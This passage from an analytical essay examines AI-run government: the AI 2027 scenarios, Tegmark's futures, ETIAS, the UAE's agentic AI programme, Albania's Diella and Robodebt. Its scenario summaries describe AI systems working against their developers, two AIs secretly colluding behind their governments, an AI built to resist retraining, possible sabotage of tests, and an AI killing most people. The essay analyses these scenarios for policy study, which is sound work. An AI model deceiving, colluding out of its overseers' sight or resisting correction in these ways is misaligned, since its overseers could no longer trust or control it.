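According to Tegmark, most people think the dictatorship is good, although some find their lives pleasant but meaningless. Those who want more say over society keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. An opinion poll in that society therefore could not establish that the majority's approval is sincere, although an author can stipulate that it is. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises another of the book's futures, the "protector god", in which an AI preserves people's feeling of control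 and hides so well that many doubt it exists. That would be closer to "The Evitable Conflict", and a poll would reveal even less, since people cannot approve or disapprove of a government they do not know they have.

### A treaty that enforces itself

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty between the United States and China. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings after evidence emerges that OpenBrain's best model is working against the company. In both endings, the two countries' AI systems together design another AI, Consensus-1, to carry out the treaty.

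In the "race" ending, a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model. By 2029 both countries have built up arsenals under AI direction, and their governments accept a peace treaty that the AI systems propose. The treaty only settles how the two systems will share what they already control. Each country then replaces its AI with Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted goals of the two systems that designed it, although it is supposed to help both nations flourish. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, while their leaders lead in appearance only. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that humans probably had their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, long before the treaty.

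In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain abandons its suspect model and eventually builds a trustworthy one. In July 2028 the Chinese AI, which does not care about China, secretly offers the American AI a bargain. The two AIs hide it behind a public treaty that gives both countries most of what they want. The American AI reports everything to the White House, while China's leaders hear only the public version. Under the treaty, both countries install chips that can run only Consensus-1, a new AI that puts enforcing the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Around 2030, China's government falls in a bloodless coup that the AI systems had planned for years. Countries then join a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control.

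People in this ending are comfortable too. Whether they can influence their government depends on the ten to twenty executives and officials who control the American AI. *AI 2027* leaves open whether this group would give up its power, which might lead to democracy, or keep it indefinitely, which would be a coup by the definition used earlier.

The treaty is designed to work without trust between the countries. Suppose each country starts with 100 units of computing power, as a rough measure of strength, and both replace their chips at the same pace. When the replacement is 30 per cent complete, a country that breaks the treaty has 70 units on its side. It faces 130 units, made up of the other country's 100 and the 30 at home that now enforce the treaty. At 50 per cent, the balance is 50 against 150, so breaking the treaty becomes less attractive as the replacement proceeds.

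The calculation changes when the partners are unequal. At one stage of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as its rival. If the United States had 500 units and China 100, the United States could break the treaty at the 30 per cent mark and still have 350 units against 250. It would end up with less than China only after the 40 per cent mark. Until then, China would need some other reason to trust the United States.

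Kokotajlo and colleagues say that such a mechanism is impossible today and would require a solution to the alignment problem. Even with one, the treaty would work only if neither government could take back the control it had delegated, because a promise that either could cancel would not reassure the other. Two governments could therefore surrender control to an AI for a sensible reason, to protect themselves from each other.

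### Four ways to share AI-run law

States could come under the same AI-run law by signing a treaty that AI systems negotiate or enforce, adopting the same rules in machine-readable form, buying the same models from the same supplier, or belonging to a supranational body that automates its own law. These four routes differ in how much AI they need and in whether anyone has to agree to a shared system.

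Fully automating treaty enforcement would require the most capable AI. Automation is currently used only for monitoring. The network built to verify the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses software to process signals from monitoring stations around the world. Analysts then review the results, and governments judge whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

Machine-readable rules may not need AI. The EU's TARIC database holds customs duties and trade restrictions as electronic data, which national customs offices receive in daily updates. Importers in Lisbon and Helsinki therefore pay the same duty on the same product from the same country. People wrote the rules and can look them up, so officials can still check a disputed charge by hand. This would change if an AI system also decided which product category a new device belonged to, or redrafted the categories. Sharing a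 format also does not mean sharing law, since two governments could use the same software to encode quite different tax systems.

Governments that buy AI models from the same supplier could end up with uniform rules without any agreement between them. Suppose thirty governments use AI models to draft regulations, and fifteen of them buy from the same company. If that company changed how its model balanced privacy against policing, draft laws in fifteen countries might shift in the same direction within weeks. No parliament would have voted to harmonise its laws with the others, and each might think it was considering a purely national proposal.

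Governments can resist this by instructing the same model differently, and legislatures can amend its drafts. Changing supplier also looks easier than leaving a treaty. But if the companies trained their models on much the same text, a new supplier's model might give similar advice, and a ministry that had lost its own drafters would still need a supplier. The risk is greatest for governments that bring AI into lawmaking, as the United Arab Emirates does. It would also grow if fewer companies came to dominate the market. *AI 2027* assumes a single dominant American company, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaces it with three that are only a month apart in AI development, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of that year.

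### What the EU plans to automate at its borders

The clearest real example of a supranational body automating its own law is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). It will screen visitors who do not need a visa, including Americans and Britons, before they travel to 30 European countries. The EU created it with a single regulation in 2018. Applicants will pay €20 (Donmez, 2026, *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*), and an authorisation will generally last three years.

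Austria.info's *ETIAS* lists the information applicants must give, including their education, occupation, criminal convictions and past travel to conflict zones. Under the regulation, software compares the form with European and international police and migration databases and with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime. It also uses screening rules to find combinations of characteristics, such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation, that officials have associated with a security, migration or health risk.

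If none of these checks produces a match, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If one does, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, first check whether the match is real, since the applicant may only share a name with someone on a list. A case that remains doubtful goes to officials in one of the participating countries, who must assess it individually and may not refuse anyone merely because a screening rule produced a match. Only a person can refuse an application, and a rejected applicant can appeal in the country that made the decision, under that country's law. Most decisions should take minutes, but according to Austria.info, a request for more information can add up to 14 days and an interview up to 30.

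By the definitions used so far, this is shared and partly automated law with considerable human control. People choose the screening rules, which are much simpler than any in the scenarios. Still, changing one rule would alter who gets extra scrutiny in all 30 countries at once. People the software wrongly approves will not complain, so governments would need to check a random sample of approvals as well as hear appeals.

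ETIAS is also not yet running. The EU expected to start it in 2021. By August 2026, according to Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date*, the official website had dropped its latest target, the last quarter of that year, and described the system as "currently not in operation". In mid-October, Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that a 2026 launch was unlikely and that the EU had announced no new date. Donmez links the uncertainty to technical trouble and long queues at a related system that records travellers' fingerprints and faces at the border. These countries already share a regulation, a border agency and several databases, yet a fairly modest joint system is at least five years late. States with less in common would probably find a joint system harder to launch.

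### Shared law about AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI regulates AI systems, but no AI system interprets or enforces it. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. States that join undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For instance, they must give people whose rights an AI system has significantly affected enough information to challenge its use. Each state decides which laws and authorities will achieve this, and human representatives meet to discuss how the convention is working. A state can leave at roughly three months' notice. The EU AI Act, which includes rules on human oversight, also regulates AI without having AI systems interpret or enforce it, so neither is an example of government by AI.

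The *AI 2027* team has since recommended an agreement of this kind in a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway acceleration in AI development and take a decade to solve alignment while keeping the process reversible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. The two governments would jointly limit AI, rather than being limited by an AI as they are under Consensus-1.

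The distinction could fade in practice. Inspectors might need AI to analyse reports from millions of chips. If governments came to accept the software's findings about who had cheated, AI would in effect be running part of the law about AI. A rule that only human inspectors may declare a violation would help if they could examine the evidence themselves.

### Sovereignty, mistrust and the right to leave

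States give up some power when they expect to gain from it. Tegmark explains this with game theory. Members of a group may all benefit if a higher authority can punish cheats, and the arrangement is stable as long as no member would do better by changing its strategy. He gives the European Union as an example of states giving up some power to coordinate better. Whether states agree to this depends on the terms. In ETIAS, governments accepted common checks but insisted on keeping the final decision to refuse a traveller.

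Mistrust of another state's AI may be harder to overcome. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably deceiving it, and offer to prove this if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick. The Americans then supply tests that China can run in its own data centres, and the AI passes. The Americans reply that the AI may have sabotaged the tests. Both sides are being reasonable, because full inspection would expose a state's most valuable secrets and anything less leaves room for doubt. Designing the system jointly would help only if experts on both sides could understand what they had built, and by that stage of the story they depend on AI to understand it.

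Differences in values also make shared law difficult. Diplomats often reach agreement by choosing words that each government can read in its own way, but software that decides cases needs a definite answer every time. If states try to settle all the answers in advance, they may never agree, and if they leave gaps for an AI system to fill, it will make choices that no government approved. The committee in *AI 2027* faces this problem when it asks whether its AI should balance the interests of all humans or only of Americans, and it mostly avoids answering. Tegmark's sectors reduce the number of questions that need a common answer, but someone still has to decide which questions those are.

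How easily members can leave a shared system affects both its strength and its danger. Before Britain left the EU in 2020, Parliament passed an act that kept most EU rules in force as domestic law. It could do this because the rules were text that British officials and judges could apply. A country that left an AI-run framework might keep the text but lose the model, the data and the software updates, and it might no longer have staff who could work without them. Governments could prepare by insisting on a copy of the system and keeping some offices that work without it. But a shared system is less able to bind members that can leave easily, which is why the designers of Consensus-1 make leaving almost impossible. Most governments are unlikely to accept such terms unless they fear something worse, as both governments do in *AI 2027*.

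### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent. *AI 2027*, for example, describes how the threat of war with each other might lead two governments to knowingly install an AI they could never dismiss. Writing out each step also shows which assumptions matter most. Asimov's world depends on the First Law, and Tegmark's depends on the Omegas giving their AI the right goal on the first try. Kokotajlo and colleagues did more than most to test *AI 2027*. They repeatedly asked what would happen next, rewrote a complete draft from scratch, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

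None of this makes the outcome probable, because a story with many steps, like the five-link chain, can fail at any of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story one of many possible futures and think AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in the story. Writing more scenarios does not show how likely each one is. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios with two endings each, but that is no reason to give each ending a 10 per cent chance. Each of Tegmark's futures is taken seriously by at least one respected AI researcher he knows, but he still writes that "we have no idea what will happen" if people build human-level AI.

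Published scenarios may also be unrepresentative because writers need a plot, and thirty ministries slowly adopting the same drafting software do not provide much of one. That route requires no superintelligence, treaty or coup. It is also easier to investigate, because researchers could check whether new regulations are becoming more alike among countries that use the same model, compared with countries that do not.

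## National programmes: what the United Arab Emirates and Albania have handed over

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania have announced that AI will do work that ministers and officials used to do. The UAE plans to move half of its federal government to AI agents within two years, and is building a system to help write its laws. Albania gave a chatbot the title of minister and a role in awarding public contracts. Both governments have so far handed over less than their announcements suggested, though the UAE has the money and organisation to go much further.

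### The target of half the government

Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as collecting an applicant's records, checking them and issuing a permit. On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that 50 per cent of federal sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The stated purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two* quotes his post on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

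The prime minister will have ministers and directors general assessed partly on how quickly they adopt the new system, as well as on the quality of the work and their mastery of AI. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, object to this in *Beware of Government by AI*, calling speed of adoption "a vendor's metric". A minister who spends six months studying a service and concludes that an agent should not run it has done something useful, but will look slow. Quality also counts, but mistakes may take more than two years to surface, while the launch of an agent is visible at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicted that competition between states would push governments towards AI, and here the prime minister has also made his own ministries compete with each other.

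In May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head. These teams set targets and choose the indicators for judging the change, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). More than 300 officials from 50 federal bodies then attended a workshop where each body had to pick one service or operation and launch an agent for it within 90 days. Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* reports that the officials discussed choosing work that was frequent, affected many people and had clear procedures and current data. Those criteria favour routine tasks over difficult judgements, and routine tasks are probably the safer place to begin.

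Two bodies at the centre of government have set higher targets. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions, and the Presidential Court 75 per cent of its services, Zawya reports. The minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, leads the whole programme. One aim is to shorten the time needed to prepare policies and legislation, so the ministry's conversion would affect much more than paperwork.

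Progress has been slower than the government's language in April implied. In September, officials said the first phase had been spent building skills, surveying the government's work and setting priorities, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Most projects were still to come. By mid-October the government had launched its first agents in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

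On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Two days later 17 national and international partners joined the platform. *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (The National, 2026) describes the platform as managing government processes "with little human intervention". The government also plans to open an assistant called Mira to the public in March 2027, so that people can ask for services in their own words.

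### What counts as half?

The 50 per cent could mean very different things, and each ministry's own team helps decide which. Suppose a ministry runs twenty services. Ten handle renewals and certificates, making 950,000 decisions a year that take an official six minutes each. The other ten handle disputes, inspections and hardship cases, making 50,000 decisions a year that take four hours each. If the ministry gives the first ten services to agents, it could truthfully report that it has converted 50 per cent of its services, 95 per cent of its decisions or about 32 per cent of its working time (95,000 hours out of 295,000).

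The ministry must also decide when a service counts as converted. Mohamed Roushdy, a chief information officer at a finance company, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services. He thought trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If an agent that fills in a form counts the same as one that issues a permit, the government could meet its target whether officials still decide every case or very few.

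The wording has changed since April, but the policy may not have. The November strategy, in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), aims for "models supported by Agentic AI", which sounds milder than autonomous decision-making. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) called the same technology "assistive AI", but the newspaper returned to "agentic" two days later. The Arabic phrase in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* literally means "self-executing". Some of the difference may come from translation, so the change in wording is poor evidence that the government has retreated.

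At an August workshop on using AI in policy and strategy, officials worked under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). This principle can hold even if AI "analyses, decides, executes", because a minister can lead by choosing the policy and the limits while agents decide each application within them. In Danaher's terms, a human may be in the loop when the policy is set but not when an application is decided. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the slogan whether a person will read the file.

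### Which decisions need no human

In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI. He said the government was not considering the other 30 per cent because the risk of a mistake was too high. To reach 50 per cent of all services, it would have to convert about five in every seven of those it considers suitable. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs are aiming above the government-wide 70 per cent. Their own work may contain fewer risky services, but such high targets are a little surprising in bodies so close to the president and the Cabinet.

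Al Olama also said that agents may not, at least for now, make any decision that could affect a person's livelihood, which he called a red line. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes his reason: "we don't know the true capabilities of technology". He gave passport renewal as a task that agents could handle.

The rule would protect people well if officials read it broadly, but a broad reading would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme. Tax auditing was among the first areas to get agents, and an audit can ruin a small business. Mira will first focus on services that include issuing and renewing work permits, which the foreign residents who make up most of the UAE's population need to earn a living there. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, has given the example of an agent that both processes and issues a trade licence.

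Governments could reconcile these uses with the red line by letting agents approve applications but leaving every refusal to a person, which is how ETIAS is supposed to work at Europe's borders. A tax agent could likewise pick out returns for an inspector without deciding what anyone owes. Delays would need the same care as refusals, because a worker whose renewal is delayed may lose their job even without a refusal.

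The government has built what Al Olama calls a control tower to supervise the agents. Every agent must connect to it, and the tower records each action and the reasoning behind it. People and other AI systems audit the agents continuously. This is a serious safeguard, more than many governments have for their human officials, though a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its answer.

The tower's usefulness depends on the auditors. Government entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions over the past year, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If agents handled half of these, and each check took 15 minutes as in the invented benefits agency, checking them all would take 38.5 million hours a year, the work of nearly 26,000 people. That is about a third of the 80,000 federal employees the government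 plans to train. Most transactions are surely too trivial to need a check, and a random sample would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but a worker whose permit went wrong would still need someone to complain to.

Reports differ on who said that the institution which deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. Gulf News attributes the statement to Al Olama, while WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes almost the same words to Gabon's digital minister, who sat on the same panel. If WAM is right, the clearest statement of responsibility that day came from a visiting minister rather than a UAE official.

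According to Al Bayan, Al Hammadi has since said that when an agent handles a licence application, the applicant should be able to learn who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. Applicants would then have a real way to contest decisions, if ministries put this into practice. The UAE has data protection and cybercrime laws but no general AI law, as Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* explains. In June it created an authority to set standards for AI in government and ensure that federal bodies comply. Al Olama chairs it, and it reports to the Cabinet, which also set the 50 per cent target.

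### Figures that measure adoption

The strategy's other targets are precise but not very informative. For example, the government wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90 per cent. If 95 of every 100 decisions are correct today, accuracy cannot rise by 90 per cent. Errors could fall by 90 per cent, from five in 100 to one in 200, but auditors could confirm this only if someone had properly measured the present error rate.

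The target of cutting the time for government operations by at least half is easier to check, but an agency can halve its average time by answering easy cases instantly while hard ones wait longer. Customer satisfaction with priority services was already 92 per cent before the programme had done much, and it could stay high even if agents wrongly refused one applicant in fifty.

None of these numbers measures effective control. To measure it, the government would have to publish how often officials overrule agents, how many complaints succeed and whether a ministry can run a service for a week with its agents switched off. The last test matters most for judging dependency. Training 80,000 employees to use AI tools is sensible, but it does not keep them practised at working without those tools, and none of the strategy targets WAM lists is for preserving that skill.

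Announcements can also exaggerate how much control a government has handed over. A government that wants to look like a world leader in AI has a reason to describe ordinary automation as autonomous decision-making. The UAE's programme may be less radical than both its supporters and its critics have assumed.

### Laws that AI helps to write

In April 2025, a year before the 50 per cent target, the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run an AI system for researching, drafting, evaluating and enacting laws. The government expected the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, according to the Dubai Media Office.

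This is the UAE's more ambitious project on the scale used earlier, which runs from advice to sign-off to rule-making. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* places the UAE in "a stream of other countries" already using AI to write legislation.

A government white paper of January 2026 describes the design. The Cabinet's general secretariat wrote it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an AI company in the Emirati group G42. Its central idea is a "digital twin" of the country's law, a live electronic copy linked to public services, enforcement and the courts. According to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin would track the effects of laws, propose amendments and simulate how a change might affect the economy and society. The white paper describes AI as an assistant and human judgement as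 the final authority, as Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*.

Khaleej Times' *الإمارات تُحدّث 90% من تشريعاتها في 4 سنوات* reported that Al Hammadi wants the model to follow what people say on social media about a law and suggest changes in response. It should also communicate with the courts to check whether their rulings comply with the law. Officials must be able to trace every output to a legal basis and stop the model if its results are biased or harmful. The model may report violations but not impose penalties. She said people are still in charge "at this stage".

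These safeguards are sensible, and finding laws that courts apply inconsistently is useful work that legislatures often neglect. But one connected system would help write a law, monitor how courts apply it and then evaluate whether it had worked. If the model misinterprets the purpose of a tenancy law, it may draft a poor amendment, flag the judges who read the law correctly, and report that the amendment succeeded. A person with final authority would need another source of information to notice the error. The government could reduce this danger by having separate people, or at least a separate system, evaluate the results.

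The promised speed could also reduce the time for human judgement. A law might take ten months, with six for research and drafting and four for consultation and deliberation. Even if AI did the research and drafting instantly, the process would be only 60 per cent shorter. To reach 70 per cent, the government would also have to cut a month from consultation and deliberation. Real proportions differ from law to law, and "up to 70 per cent" may describe only the best case. AI could also help with consultation, such as by sorting comments, but people would still need time to argue about them.

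The lawmaking system is still unfinished. According to Al Bayan, Al Hammadi said in November 2026 that the government hoped to make it available in 2027, with specialists reviewing its drafts. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026) reports her assurance that oversight and decision-making will stay in human hands. The government updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation in four years before the system was ready, so it evidently still has people who can revise laws. It won't be clear until the 2030s whether it keeps them once drafts arrive automatically.

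In September 2026 Sheikh Mohammed presented the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised assistants that analyse proposed policies and laws, compare them with practice abroad and with earlier Cabinet decisions, and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. Ministers can reject the recommendations, and they could also use the system to find weaknesses in a proposal that a ministry would rather hide. But if every minister reads the same recommendation before a meeting, they may have fewer reasons to disagree.

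The US Department of Transportation also planned to use Google's Gemini, a language model, to draft regulations, ProPublica reported in January 2026. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. These steps test the text whether a person or a model wrote it. They would offer less protection if the department also used AI to read the comments and write the answers, or if it issued proposals faster than outsiders could study them. Because the report describes plans, it does not establish how much of any rule in force a model wrote.

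### Diella, a minister without powers

Diella, Albania's AI minister, began in January 2025 as a customer service assistant on e-Albania, the government's portal for online services. By September, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, people had used it 972,000 times, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. These figures are respectable for a customer service tool, but they don't measure Diella's ability to judge construction bids.

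That month the prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence and assigned it to public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports his argument that AI would reduce corruption and nepotism by limiting human discretion over tenders. The argument had some appeal because the European Commission's reports on Albania regularly mention irregularities in public contracts. After the appointment, the government showed parliament a pre-recorded video in which the avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, promised decisions free from favouritism and corruption.

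Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella. In February 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, relaying a report by the Spanish newspaper *El País*, quoted him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data and provide answers quickly. He still promised tenders completely free of corruption.

Diella was supposed to prevent bribery by taking discretion away from officials who had relatives and friends among the bidders, but if officials make the final decision, a bidder can still bribe them. An AI recommendation might make a corrupt choice easier to spot if someone publishes it and investigates when officials depart from it. That would be a worthwhile reform, but it would depend more on auditors and prosecutors than on having a minister that cannot be bribed.

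An impartial evaluation also does not help if someone has rigged the tender beforehand. If an official writes requirements for a software contract that only one company can meet, Diella could apply them fairly and still choose that company every time. Bribes would instead go to whoever writes the requirements, supplies the data or maintains the system.

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have made allegations of roughly this kind against the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI). They accuse officials there of manipulating tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The contracts were worth tens of millions of euros, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Digi24 reports that the case also includes an allegation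 that the group kidnapped and intimidated a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender. The accusations are unproven, and nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella's platform to commit the alleged offences, but the people under investigation ran the agency that would have controlled it.

According to ABC Color, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found in September 2026 that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year after the appointment. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella as a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, had cautioned in February that it was too early to judge a system meant to detect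 irregularities and check whether bidders met the requirements, and by September there was little to evaluate.

### Who answers for a minister that is not a person?

Albania's president signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but not for Diella, the virtual minister, according to *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*, a Bulgarian report from September 2025. Instead, his decrees made Rama responsible for establishing and running Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions, arguing that the president had created a ministerial post the constitution did not allow.

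The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It did not examine the merits. The provisions applied only to Rama and set no general rule that the court could review, and the members of parliament had not shown that any of their own powers had been infringed. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court therefore did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

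According to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the Constitutional Court treated Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. The court reasoned that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official or body to whom the law gives a power remains responsible for how it is exercised through AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports further conditions, including a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

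Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and that the government could not excuse presenting software as a minister by calling it a matter of image. A third judge agreed with the outcome but thought the court had discussed questions it had not been asked.

The majority's principle is good because it prevents officials from blaming the software, but it does not make the software easier to check. If Diella ranked 40 bids for a road contract incorrectly and an official signed for the top one, the losing bidders could hold the official responsible, even if she had only an hour to review the ranking and no access to the method. The official would be in much the same position as Niu's emperors. The court's requirement of human oversight could prevent this, but only if the procurement rules give officials the time and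 evidence to disagree with the ranking.

### Control and exit in the two countries

People retain formal control in both countries. The UAE's Cabinet can change the strategy or stop an agent, and Albania's court has ruled that Diella has no powers of its own. Effective control is harder to compare because the UAE has only begun to deploy its agents and Albania has done little beyond writing the specifications. Officials still award the contracts in Albania, so it is not yet an example of governance by AI as defined here. The UAE will become one if its agents decide ordinary applications without human involvement, and its plans for low-risk services suggest that they will.

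Albania could easily reverse its decision, since withdrawing Diella's title would change little at the procurement agency. The UAE has taken some care to avoid depending on a single company. Its platform will offer different commercial and open-source models, some of them hosted in the country, which makes it easier to switch AI suppliers. Returning to human administration would be much harder once ministries had redesigned their procedures around agents, which is an explicit aim of the strategy. Because the platform is shared, many federal bodies could reach that point at about the same time.

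Other governments may follow before anyone knows how well this works. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that the UAE was setting a new benchmark for its Gulf neighbours, who would probably feel pressure to match it. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect similar pressure beyond the Gulf. This spread, the fourth link in the chain, is still a prediction. Albania's experience might discourage other governments from following, or lead them to choose a less conspicuous title for an AI system.

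The biggest difference is who can find out that something has gone wrong. In the UAE, Sheikh Mohammed could halt a failing programme faster than most democratic leaders, if he heard about the failure. But the officials best placed to tell him will know that he is grading them partly on speed. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country lacks democratic checks and has limited press freedom, so outsiders may not tell him either.

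In Albania, prosecutors pursued the heads of the agency, opposition politicians went to the Constitutional Court, and journalists got the procurement agency to admit that the system was unfinished. The actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella also sued, seeking the minister's suspension. None of this removed Diella, but within about a year it had revealed most of the gap between Diella's title and its actual work. Albania's programme looks worse than the UAE's partly because so many people were free to examine it, whereas most of what people outside the UAE government know about its AI agents comes from the ministers responsible for them.

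## Withdrawn systems and legal limits: can delegation be reversed?

Australia and the Netherlands have both withdrawn automated systems that helped officials decide who owed welfare money or whom to investigate for fraud. Robodebt, the Australian scheme, spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights, and the Dutch systems gave people risk scores. None of these systems was modern AI. The cases show how institutions react when software goes wrong, but they offer little evidence about how hard it would be to replace a system that nobody understands.

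### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only what employers reported, which might be a single annual total. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

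Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, a mismatch could become a debt without any of this work. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department sent people a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and calculated the benefit they should have received.

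Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150. (These rates are invented.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. She receives $7,800 and is entitled to all of it.

The tax office recorded $26,000 in earnings for the year. The software divides this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it counts $1,000 in earnings for every fortnight she was out of work. At that income, her benefit should have been $425 lower each fortnight, half of the $850 above the threshold. Over 13 fortnights this creates a false debt of $5,525, and Robodebt's 10 per cent penalty raises it to $6,077.50.

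The calculation would have been correct for someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight and hid it. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that only about 5 per cent of people who had earnings while on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. On youth payments the share was below 3 per cent.

Deanna Amato's case closely resembled the example. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment, and Centrelink, the department's welfare agency, billed her $2,754. After she sued, Centrelink recalculated the debt at $1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). The agency had already taken more than $1,700 from her tax refund.

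Most people found it much harder to contest a debt. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

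From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, where its officers had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, objected to averaging because the law required actual fortnightly income. The department's policy staff added that averaged debts might be wrong. In February 2015 ministers learned from a briefing that the plan would need new legislation, and the minister for social services agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the legal changes.

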